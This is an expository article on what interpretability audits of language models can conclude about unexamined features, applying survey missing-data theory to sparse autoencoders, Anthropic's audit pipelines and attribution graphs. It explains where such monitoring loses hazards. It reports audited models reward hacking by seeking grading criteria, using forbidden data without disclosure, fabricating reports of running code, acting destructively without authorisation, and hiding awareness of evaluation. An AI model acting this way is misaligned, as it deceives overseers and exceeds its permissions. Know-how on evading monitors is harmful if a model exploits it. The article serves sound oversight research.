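# What an interpretability audit of some features can say about the features it did not examine

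## What does an interpretability audit examine, and what does it leave out?

An interpretability audit examines the inside of an AI model. In most safety testing, testers give the model prompts and read its responses. These tests can show that a model will do something harmful, but a clean result doesn't rule out that another prompt would have brought out the behaviour. Auditors therefore also look at the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and search them for patterns associated with deception, hidden goals or dangerous knowledge. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists verifying the absence of a capability as one of the tasks that most need this kind of inspection.

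Auditors' tools can split a model's internal activity into millions of parts, and auditors look closely at only a fraction of them. Statisticians have worked for decades on what can be concluded about cases nobody observed, under the names of missing data and survey nonresponse. In a survey, for example, people who never return the questionnaire may differ from those who do. Few published audits of AI models use the methods that came out of that work, so much of what follows applies results from statistics to audits.

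### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, a few thousand long in a mid-sized model, and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The list at a given layer is the model's activation there. Engineers call the running total the residual stream.

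A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the list has entries by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible lists, with slight overlap between directions. A feature is a direction or pattern in this internal activity that researchers take to represent one concept. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

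The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that engineers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. An early large-scale example comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Write $x$ for the activation. An encoder first computes how strongly latent $i$ fires:

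$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the latent stays silent unless $x$ points far enough along the encoder's direction $w_i$. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired, where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to latent $i$ and $c$ is a constant:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these quantities to keep the following loss small, averaged over a great deal of text:

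$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises every latent that fires, so training produces a dictionary in which few latents fire at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this second penalty. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and in each, an average of fewer than 300 fired per token. When the model read the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latents included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for the names of landmarks.

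A latent is not necessarily a feature, although many papers use the two words interchangeably. The loss contains no term for whether the model itself computes with the dictionary entry $d_i$, so the entry may match a feature the model uses, part of one, or almost nothing the model uses. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents recur.

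### From a latent to a safety judgement

Training gives a latent a direction but no label, so researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and have a language model write a short description of what they share. They can then test it by having a model predict, from the description alone, where the latent will fire on new text. For each of several latents, Templeton and colleagues also had a model rate how well the text at about a thousand activations fitted the proposed label. The text fitted well where the latent fired strongly and less well where it fired weakly. The researchers found it much harder to measure whether a latent fires on all the text that its label describes.

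Researchers can also intervene by holding a latent at several times its normal maximum and watching what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent for scam emails, the model wrote a scam email that its safety training would ordinarily have prevented.

Deciding whether a latent is dangerous takes a further step. A latent that fires on talk of deception may only help the model follow the plot of a novel, and Templeton and colleagues warn against conflating knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A feature is hazardous if it represents or drives behaviour the auditors want to rule out. It counts as examined only after a person or model has both explained it and judged it for safety.

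### Five kinds of missing part

Some layers are never examined with an SAE. Templeton and colleagues studied only one layer, halfway through the model. They suspected that many features are spread across several layers, in which case an SAE trained on one layer captures them only partly or not at all.

Even within a layer that auditors do decompose, the copy $\hat{x}$ differs from $x$, and no latent accounts for the difference. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Some of that remainder may be noise, and some may be features whose geometry the SAE cannot capture. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design can pick up only concepts with a certain geometry.

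Some evidence suggests that a hazard can sit in such a remainder. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a dictionary on four models, fitted it to a fifth, the target, and then trained a second dictionary on whatever the first failed to reconstruct. They had planted hidden objectives in the target, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. The planted mechanism ranked first in the second dictionary in all six runs, three for each of two target models. An ordinary SAE, trained for comparison on one of the targets, Mistral, did not rank the mechanism first. The remainder was large by design because the first dictionary was not trained on the target, so the experiment does not show how often an SAE's own errors conceal hazards.

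An audit also leaves out latents that nobody labels. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their dictionaries held too many latents to inspect them all, so they used prompts on topics of interest to find ones to examine.

Other latents are labelled but never reviewed by a person. Automatic labelling can cover far more latents than anyone will read about, and a reviewer working down the list will naturally skip labels that sound harmless. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a safety team analyses the 1,000 latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that drives deception and concludes that the model has become safer, while latents with innocent descriptions still contribute to deception.

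Last, a reviewed latent can have the wrong label. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how its labels were checked. A language model drafted labels from the tokens each feature favours, and one author checked them. A candidate feature for the legal sense of "guilty" actually favoured words for positive emotion, so the author left it out of the count. A second model then classified 91 features three times without seeing the author's labels. Its three runs agreed unanimously on 93.4% of the features, but it matched the author's ratings on only 81.8% of the features' appearances. A classifier can therefore be consistent without being accurate, although these figures don't show whether the model or the author was wrong when they disagreed. A label can also be too broad. In absorption, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a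 more specific latent activates instead. The reviewer can't detect this from examples where the latent does activate, since they all fit the label.

Auditors draw the features they examine from a list called the frame. Layers without an SAE and activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct are outside the frame, so reviewing more features will not cover them. A survey statistician would call this undercoverage. Unlabelled and unreviewed latents are in the frame but have not been examined, which is a form of nonresponse. Mislabelled latents count as examined, but their labels are wrong, which is measurement error. A survey statistician would expect a larger review budget to fix only the nonresponse.

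### Notation and a running example

Let $N$ be the number of features in the frame. In an SAE audit the frame is in practice a list of latents, so $N$ counts latents. For each one, let $R_i = 1$ if auditors examined it and $R_i = 0$ if they did not, and let $Y_i = 1$ if it is hazardous and $Y_i = 0$ if it is harmless. Auditors learn $Y_i$ only where $R_i = 1$. (Some authors reverse the indicator and write $R = 1$ for a missing value.)

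Suppose an SAE has 1,000,000 latents, and auditors examine 100,000 of them and find 20 hazardous. Assume for now that every judgement is correct. The rate among the examined latents is then one in 5,000. If the same rate holds for the rest, the SAE has 200 hazardous latents, and 180 of them are among the 900,000 that the auditors did not examine.

Everything rests on that "if". Writing $q$ for the share of hazardous latents among the 900,000 that nobody examined, the total is

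$$T = 20 + 900{,}000\,q$$

If the proportion is the same among the unexamined features as among the examined ones, $q$ is 0.0002. But the audit's records would look the same if $q$ were zero and the total were 20, or if $q$ were 0.01 and the total were 9,020. To prefer one value over another, auditors need to know something about how the 100,000 were chosen.

### Why a feature goes unexamined

The selection mechanism is the process that determines which features auditors examine. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to be missing. His answer led to the three categories of missing data that statisticians now use. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate these categories with a school survey of obesity in which some pupils did not report their weight. Each of their cases has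 a counterpart among latents. Let $X_i$ stand for properties recorded for every latent in the dictionary, such as how often it fires.

Data are missing completely at random when examination has nothing to do with any property of the feature:

$$P(R = 1 \mid X, Y) = P(R = 1)$$

In an audit, a computer picks 100,000 latents at random, so chance decides which ones go unexamined, just as it decides which pupils in the school lose their questionnaires. The examined latents therefore resemble the others, apart from chance differences, and 200 is a fair estimate of the total.

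Data are missing at random when examination depends only on the recorded properties:

$$P(R = 1 \mid X, Y) = P(R = 1 \mid X)$$

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because what is missing may be far from random overall. Suppose teenagers of certain ages at a school refuse to give their weight, but the school knows everyone's age. Similarly, auditors might examine half of the latents that fire often and one in twenty of those that fire rarely, chosen at random within each group. If rare latents are more often hazardous, the estimate of 200 hazardous latents is too low, but the auditors can correct it by calculating the rate separately for each group.

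The repair works only if reviewers have examined some latents in every group. Reviewers who examine only the 100,000 most frequent latents also choose by a recorded property alone, so their data are formally missing at random, but they have no observations below the cut-off. Mohan and Pearl exclude such cases from their general definition of what an analyst can recover, because without some observed cases for each combination of properties, the missing values could be anything.

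Data are missing not at random when examination depends on the hazard itself, even among features with the same recorded properties. In the school example, obese pupils don't report their weight because they are embarrassed. Among latents, being hazardous can make examination either more or less likely. Reviewers who search with prompts about deception will examine hazardous latents more readily than harmless ones, so the examined group will contain a higher proportion of hazards than the rest, and the figure of 200 is probably too high. If hazardous latents instead tend to fire on text that looks innocent, reviewers will pass over them and 200 is too low. Both can happen in one audit, in which case nobody can tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

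The audit's records are not enough to determine which category applies. Testing whether $Y$ influences $R$ among latents with equal $X$ would require comparing $Y$ between examined and unexamined latents, but the audit has no $Y$ for the unexamined ones. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that the term "missing completely at random" does not appear in Rubin's paper, and that later authors have used "missing at random" for two different conditions, one about the pattern of gaps that occurred and another about every pattern that could have occurred. The definitions above cover every possible pattern, because they describe how the auditors choose latents and not only which ones they chose.

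### Three claims an audit can make

How much the missing features matter depends on what the auditors want to report. To report how common hazardous features are, they need to estimate the total, $T$, or the rate, $T/N$. Statisticians built survey methods for this kind of estimate, which can be useful even when it is slightly wrong. An estimate of 200 is still useful if the true total is 210.

A claim that no hazardous feature exists tolerates none. It says that $T = 0$, and a single hazardous latent among the 900,000 makes it false. In the running example the claim is already dead, because the auditors found 20. But suppose they had found nothing. Proportional extrapolation would then give zero for the whole dictionary, and a reader could easily take a statement about an estimated rate for a statement about absence. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to state what share of the features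 or computations they examined and to confine the claim to it: no deception mechanism found among the components with the highest tenth of attribution scores, for instance, as opposed to no deception mechanism in the model. (An attribution score estimates how much a component contributed to an output.)

Auditors may also try to put an upper bound on how much the unexamined part of the model can affect its answers, whatever that part contains. They might remove the unexamined latents from the computation and measure how much the answers change. This doesn't require counting hazards, and a successful bound can also cover activity that the SAE's latents don't capture, because auditors can remove the SAE's reconstruction error in the same way. The weakness is that the claim is about prompts in general, but the experiment measures the effect only on the prompts that the auditors ran.

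A low rate of hazardous latents does not mean there are none, or that their effect is small. One hazardous latent in a million is a negligible rate, but that latent could have a large effect if it controls whether the model obeys a secret trigger. A model could also have a thousand hazardous latents that have hardly any effect because it never uses them to produce an answer.

### Measures of coverage

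Coverage is the share of the model that auditors examined, and it too can be measured in several ways. Coverage by count is the number of examined features divided by $N$, which is 10% in the running example. This measure is simple but depends heavily on how the engineers built the dictionary. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. An auditor who examined 100,000 of its latents could report coverage of 0.3% of all entries or about 0.8% of the live ones. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into more latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, so the same hazard might count as one feature or as eleven.

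Coverage by variance asks how much of the movement in the activations the examined part reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{E\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{E\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction from the examined latents alone. Papers usually report the figure for the whole dictionary, which is a rough upper limit on what auditors have examined.

Coverage by causal effect asks how well the model still works when it runs on the reconstruction in place of the original activation. The usual yardstick is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Wu and Che measured unexplained variance and the rise in loss on the same reconstructions. Some of their results, with "held out" marking models that the dictionary had not seen in training:

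| Model | Variance left unexplained | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (first dictionary) | 32% | 0.15 |
| Qwen (first dictionary) | 53% | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2 (second dictionary) | 41% | 0.02 |
| Mistral (first dictionary, held out) | 59% | 0.27 |
| Qwen (second dictionary, held out) | 73% | 1.04 |

The first dictionary misses far more of the variance in Qwen than in Llama, but it does only a third as much damage to Qwen's predictions of ordinary text. Much of what it misses in Qwen evidently has little to do with predicting ordinary text, though it may matter for other kinds of text.

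The measured size of an effect also depends on the comparison. Barez and colleagues describe a measure called loss recovery, which scores a reconstruction 0 if the model's loss is as high as when researchers wipe out the activation, and 1 if it matches the intact model's loss. If the intact loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.15, the recovery is 98% when wiping out the activation raises the loss to 10, but about 93% when a gentler way of wiping it out raises the loss only to 4.

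A single latent's activity is also a poor guide to its effect. Templeton and colleagues gave their model a sentence whose correct completion was the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed latents one at a time to see which the answer depended on. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five with the largest effect but ranked 70th by activity. An auditor who read only the ten most active latents on that prompt would have missed most of the reasoning, though Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

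Suppose that in the running example the examined latents are the ones that fire most often, and that a reconstruction from them alone explains half the variance and recovers 90% of the loss. The auditors could then truthfully report coverage of 10%, 50% or 90%. Even the 90% figure is weak evidence about a hazard that appears only with a rare trigger. If an unexamined latent matters on one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005.

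## How do features drop out of a real audit?

Auditors usually choose which features to examine by narrowing the material over several steps, and each step leaves something out for a different reason. The AI company Anthropic describes such steps in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Two of its 2026 cards describe different ways of narrowing the material. Attribution graphs, a research method from 2025, add another kind of loss, in which researchers examine part of the model's reasoning but still can't understand it. These examples all come from Anthropic, and other laboratories may well lose different things.

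### Latents as alarms

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April only to a limited set of partners, describes how researchers monitored the model's activations during post-training. This is the stage at which developers turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. The researchers used a large set of transcripts, each recording the task, the model's reasoning and its actions in one training episode.

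The researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot (a saved copy) from post-training. The other layers and the SAE's reconstruction error were outside the frame (the list auditors choose from). The three categories of missing data describe how auditors choose from that list, so they don't apply to anything outside it. A hazardous feature that formed after the snapshot might also have no latent of its own. Anthropic ran its analyses on various early versions of the model and warns that the behaviours it illustrates may not fully represent the final version.

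The researchers then chose the latents. They listed concepts, including reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for these concepts, which are texts that are alike except that only one involves the concept. The researchers used the pairs to find matching latents.

Whether the data at this step are missing at random depends on what the pipeline recorded. If it scored every latent by how well the latent separates the pairs, and the researchers chose by score, the data are formally missing at random, but no latent below the cut-off was examined. The researchers also added some notable latents they had come across while studying individual transcripts from their alignment investigations. A latent becomes notable there largely by firing during bad behaviour, so for these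 additions the data are missing not at random, and the additions probably make the examined group more hazardous than the rest.

Anthropic's own experiments give a reason to doubt that a list of bad-sounding concepts covers the features that matter. Researchers collected real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had acted destructively without proper authorisation, such as by deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut each session off just before the destructive act and had the model continue from there while they added directions to its activations. Directions for peaceful and relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

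Few people listing dangerous concepts would include "relaxed". The researchers found the effect because they included emotions among the directions they tested, but they chose those directions from features they thought might be relevant. The experiment therefore cannot show how many other innocent-sounding directions have the same effect.

An alarming label can mislead too. When the researchers strongly amplified a latent for "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model had been searching for login credentials, it mostly stopped searching, often because it refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour, and only stronger amplification suppressed it. Whether such a latent counts as hazardous depends on how strongly it fires, which a single yes-or-no value of $Y$ does not capture.

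### From alarms to reviewed transcripts

From this point the unit changes from latents to transcripts. The chosen latents served as alarms, and people eventually judged transcripts. The researchers sampled these periodically during post-training. If they sampled at random, the transcripts left out are missing completely at random, at least among those from the same stages of training. Conversations with users after release could not enter the sample.

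The pipeline computed the highest activation of the chosen latents on each sampled transcript. It flagged the transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a batch of transcripts used for comparison. The maximum is recorded, so the data are again missing at random, and nothing below the cut-off was examined.

A relative cut-off like this works best for rare behaviour. Suppose that 5% of transcripts contain cheating, in both the calibration set and the new sample, and that the cheating latent always activates more strongly on those transcripts than on any others. Although the latent separates the two groups perfectly, the 99th-percentile threshold falls inside the cheating group, so the pipeline flags only the top fifth of the cheating transcripts.

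Length matters as well, because a long transcript gives a latent more chances to reach a high value. If a latent passes the threshold by accident on a share $p$ of tokens, and accidents on different tokens are independent, a harmless transcript of $n$ tokens sets off the alarm with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each token independently triggers the alarm with probability $p$ = 1/100,000, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of being flagged, and one of 50,000 tokens has a 39% chance. Long transcripts will therefore be overrepresented among those flagged unless the auditors adjust for length. A latent that fires moderately throughout an episode may never trigger the alarm, even if it strongly affects the model's behavior.

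A Claude model then helped sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed clusters in which a latent had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the audited model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. This filtering is sensible, because reviewers would otherwise face too many false alarms, but it depends on a judgement about the hazard itself. When that judgement is wrong, the filter removes hazardous transcripts that looked like reading or fiction, so the data are missing not at random. The loss can be large, since one wrong decision removes a whole cluster.

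Finally, the researchers filtered what was left for notable or concerning behaviour and reviewed the most concerning clusters by hand. This step also selects by apparent hazard, but here looking hazardous makes examination more likely. The reviewed transcripts must therefore contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary ones, and the hazards it missed are disproportionately those that looked harmless. Rates measured in the reviewed set can't be applied to the rest.

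Anthropic doesn't offer one. It presents the flagged episodes as case studies and as evidence that this kind of monitoring is useful, and they do support that claim. In one, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a latent for guilt over moral wrongdoing fired. The result was a valid solution, so a reviewer who saw only the result might have had no reason to look further.

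Drawing a conclusion is harder when no concerning latents activate. In one session, the model had been told not to read certain database records. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer to its task and used it without telling anyone. Because no concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, Anthropic took the search to be an accident. This reading is plausible because latents for cheating did activate once the answer appeared, so the SAE could evidently represent something close to the relevant concept. But the reading still assumes that a plan to cheat would have activated a latent that the researchers recognised as concerning.

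Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found through the monitoring, but never used the latents' activity as a direct training signal. Training pressure could lead a model to represent hazards in less readable ways, and the data would then be missing not at random.

### Activations put into words

For the card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, the company used a different instrument, a natural language autoencoder or NLA. The two names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the design, which needs two further copies of the language model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer (AV), takes in an activation $x$ and writes a short explanation $z$. The other, the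 activation reconstructor (AR), sees only the explanation and tries to recover the activation:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; z = \mathrm{AV}(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{x} = \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. The idea is that if the activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must contain much of the information that was in the activation.

An NLA needs no list of concepts, since the verbalizer can mention anything that words can express. This removes the step at which the Mythos Preview audit lost every latent without a match on its list. But the explanation can still leave features out, because a few hundred tokens won't describe everything in an activation. A reader can't tell from the explanation whether the verbalizer omitted a concept or the activation never contained it.

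The explanations can also be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or even understandable, though it reports that they became more informative during training. Anthropic gives the example of an NLA that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch such an error by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch.

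Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across explanations and try to confirm them by other methods. They followed a similar rule in the earlier Mythos Preview audit, where they used an activation verbalizer alongside the SAE. They counted a concept as solidly established if it appeared consistently in the verbalizer's output, especially at several token positions. This rule helps filter out invented concepts, but it can also filter out real hazards. A hazard that shows up at a single token, such as when a model recognises a secret trigger, looks just like a one-off error, so researchers will tend to discard it.

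Computation also limits what an audit can cover. An SAE needs only a small computation per token, so auditors can run it over a great many transcripts. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains. At 300 tokens per explanation, covering every token of a 50,000-token transcript would produce 15 million tokens of text. Anthropic considers it impractical to use NLAs on every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training, so auditors have to choose which activations to examine.

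### Behaviour first, activations second

In the Fable 5.1 audit, Anthropic chose what to examine based on visible behaviour. It took transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model, and gave them to an investigator, a Claude model equipped with an NLA. All the activations in the published analysis came from that early snapshot. The analysis therefore left out the activations of the final, released model, and any conclusion about them assumes that later training did not change the relevant features much.

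The unflagged transcripts are missing at random in the formal sense, because whether monitoring flagged a transcript is on record, but again the audit examined none of them. This matters because an NLA is most valuable for thoughts that the model's output doesn't reveal. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability, Anthropic found signs in the NLA explanations that Claude was aware of being evaluated. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said during that test that it suspected an evaluation. If hazardous thoughts can be equally hidden, behavioural monitoring gives no reason to flag the transcripts that contain them.

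Within a flagged transcript, the investigator looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model had written or went beyond what its behaviour showed. The investigator's reports depended on which activations it read and what it judged to be a discrepancy. That judgement concerns what the audit is looking for, so the unreported passages are not missing at random. Claude then clustered the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the clusters.

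Anthropic lists ten of these patterns. In one chat session, the model had no tool for running code, but it rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and then reported how its versions had performed "in my runs". The NLA explanations at those words described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This finding is unusually solid because the transcript confirms that the model could not have run the code. The list also includes cases where the model appeared to treat the user as having approved an action when the user had not, and cases where it seemed to have decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Those claims are harder to check because only internal evidence can support them.

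Anthropic concluded that the patterns resembled those in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. This may well be right about the patterns that were found, but it doesn't extend to the unflagged transcripts. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic sampled transcripts at random, but it was looking for deliberate underperformance and didn't examine activations.

In the Mythos Preview audit, activations were used to select transcripts, and people then read the behaviour in them. In the Fable 5.1 audit, transcripts were selected by behaviour, and an investigator then read the activations. The first method would miss a hazard whose concept was not listed, and the second would miss one that produced no visible misconduct. Using both on the same model would leave fewer hazards undetected, since each could catch some that the other misses, but a hazard with an unlisted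 concept and no visible misconduct would still escape both.

Analysis of internals has meanwhile become a regular part of these cards. The company used the NLA pipeline for Claude Opus 5 before Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that follows the November card section by section, again has an entry for it.

### Attribution graphs

Features drop out of both audits mostly because nobody examines them. Researchers using attribution graphs choose a prompt and examine its graph as closely as they can, but often fail to understand what they see.

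An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to produce one token of its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) sets out the method. The researchers train a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate part of what the model's layers compute instead of reconstructing an activation. The transcoder's latents become nodes in the graph. For a given prompt, the researchers fix the model's attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from each earlier one, at their actual values. They also add the transcoder's errors as extra nodes, so that the substitute model built from the transcoder produces exactly the original model's answer.

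With attention fixed, the input to any latent $t$ is a plain sum:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{errors} + \text{constant}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier latent $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ becomes an arrow in the graph. A full graph has too many arrows to read, so software prunes the nodes and arrows that contribute little, and researchers group the remaining latents by meaning. They can test the resulting explanation by suppressing a group in the real model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

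In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves and also judged which results were satisfying. The examples in the paper are successes, and even in those they believed they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

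The failures have several causes. Each graph explains one token, but some behaviour does not depend on any single token. Long prompts and long chains of reasoning produce graphs too tangled to follow. The transcoder may have no suitable latent for an obscure topic, in which case the arrows lead back to error nodes that nobody can interpret.

Two other causes matter more for safety. First, the graph contains only the latents that fired, so it is poor at explaining why the model did not do something. If a model complied with a dangerous request because a latent that normally leads to refusal did not fire, the graph omits that latent. Second, the method takes attention as given, so the graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the earlier token. When the model repeats a name from earlier in the text, why it attended to that name is most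 of what one would want explained.

Auditors could adjust for prompt length, which is recorded, and treat the failures due to length as missing at random. They can't do this when the failure comes from the mechanism itself. If hazardous behaviour relies on silent latents or on attention more often than harmless behaviour does, the unexplained three quarters are missing not at random, and auditors can't tell whether this is so from the success rate alone.

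Later work recovered part of the attention problem. An attention head, one of the model's units for moving information between tokens, gives each pair of tokens a score, and a higher score means that more information passes between them. The score is a product of two quantities, one computed from each token's activation. If one writes both activations as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

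$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, c_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of latent $i$ at the attending token, and $g_j$ is the activity of latent $j$ at the token it attends to. The head's weights and the two latents' directions determine the constant $c_{ij}$. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues used this formula to find which pairs of features lead a head to attend where it does, for example when a model picks out the right option in a multiple-choice question.

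With 300 latents active at each token, the new view gives each head 90,000 latent pairs for every pair of tokens, so researchers again look only at the largest terms. Both sides of the product also omit whatever the latents fail to reconstruct. The published examples show that the method can work, but the researchers chose those examples, so they can't be used to update the one-quarter figure.

### Accounting for every unit

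A careful survey report records what happened at every address in the sample, whether a completed interview, a refusal, or a building that turned out to be a shop. The table below does the same for the three cases, as far as the published descriptions allow. The units differ between columns, so only the kinds of outcome can be compared.

| Outcome in a survey | Mythos Preview audit | Fable 5.1 audit | Attribution graphs |
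|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Latent, then transcript | Transcript, then activation | Prompt |
| Missing from the address list | Other layers; SAE error; features formed after the snapshot | Activations of later snapshots | Behaviour that no available prompt brings out |
| On the list, never approached | Latents matching no listed concept; transcripts outside the sample | Unflagged transcripts; activations the investigator did not read | Prompts nobody tried |
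| Ruled out as ineligible | Transcripts below the 99th percentile; clusters judged uninteresting | Passages where the investigator saw no discrepancy | None |
| Approached, no usable answer | Clusters that looked less concerning | False or incomplete explanations | About three quarters of prompts |
| Interview completed | The most concerning clusters | Clusters that people reviewed | About one quarter of prompts |
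| Numbers published for these steps | None | None | The proportion only |

The missing counts in the last row are the most serious obstacle to drawing conclusions from the two audits, because without them a reader can't tell whether a step removed a tenth of the material or nearly all of it. Moderate losses also compound quickly, since the chance of getting through the whole pipeline is the product of the chances at each step. If a hazardous transcript has a 70% chance of setting off an alarm, then a 90% chance of surviving the removal of clusters, and then a 50% chance of landing in a cluster that someone reads, about 32% of the hazardous transcripts in the sample reach a reviewer.

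Even with counts, much would depend on the row for ineligible units. A survey's response rate leaves shops out of the denominator, since no one lives there to interview. Suppose an audit flags 1,000 clusters, removes 800 as uninteresting and reviews 100 of the remaining 200. If the 800 were truly irrelevant, the auditors have covered half of what matters. If all 800 belonged in the audit, they have covered a tenth. Survey researchers meet the same difficulty with addresses where nobody ever answers the door, and one common solution is to estimate the share $e$ of doubtful addresses that are really households:

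$$\text{response rate} = \frac{100}{200 + 800\,e}$$

If $e$ is 5%, the rate is about 42%. But the auditors can't estimate $e$ from the clusters they kept, so someone has to read a sample of the ones they removed.

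## Do the missed features differ from the ones that are found?

An audit that examines a small share of a model's features can still be representative if those features resemble the rest, just as a survey with a low response rate can be if the people who answered resemble those who did not. The resemblance is harder to check in an audit because nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model. Researchers have worked around this by training SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose, by studying the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, and by training the same SAE repeatedly to see which latents recur.

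### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200 random directions. This setup favored the SAEs, because their dictionaries had exactly 3,200 entries and their training aimed for 20 active latents. To see what an SAE had recovered, the researchers found the latent closest to each true direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

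In the more realistic version of the experiment, some features fired on about 6% of activations and others on as few as one in 300,000. Each of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents at each token, recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

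The training loss accounts for this pattern. Suppose an SAE leaves out a feature whose direction has length 1 and which fires on a share $p$ of tokens with strength $a$. The squared error is then about $a^2$ on those tokens and zero on the others, so the average cost of leaving it out is

$$\text{cost} \approx p \cdot E[a^2]$$

Korznikov and colleagues drew the strengths of all features from one distribution, so in their data the explained variance an SAE lost by missing a feature depended only on how often that feature was active. With the frequencies they chose, the most common 7% of features account for about half of all activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarest 1,600 of the 3,200 features and still explain about 99% of the variance.

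SAEs can also miss features for reasons other than how often they fire. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature fire equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the BatchTopK design recovered only 3 out of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. It had found different directions that could still reconstruct most of the data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar result from 200 SAEs fitted to data with 256 known features. Their reconstruction error was close to the lowest possible, yet together they made only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches, or 0.42%. However, these SAEs used roughly ten times too many latents at once, so they were less suited to their data than Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs were to theirs.

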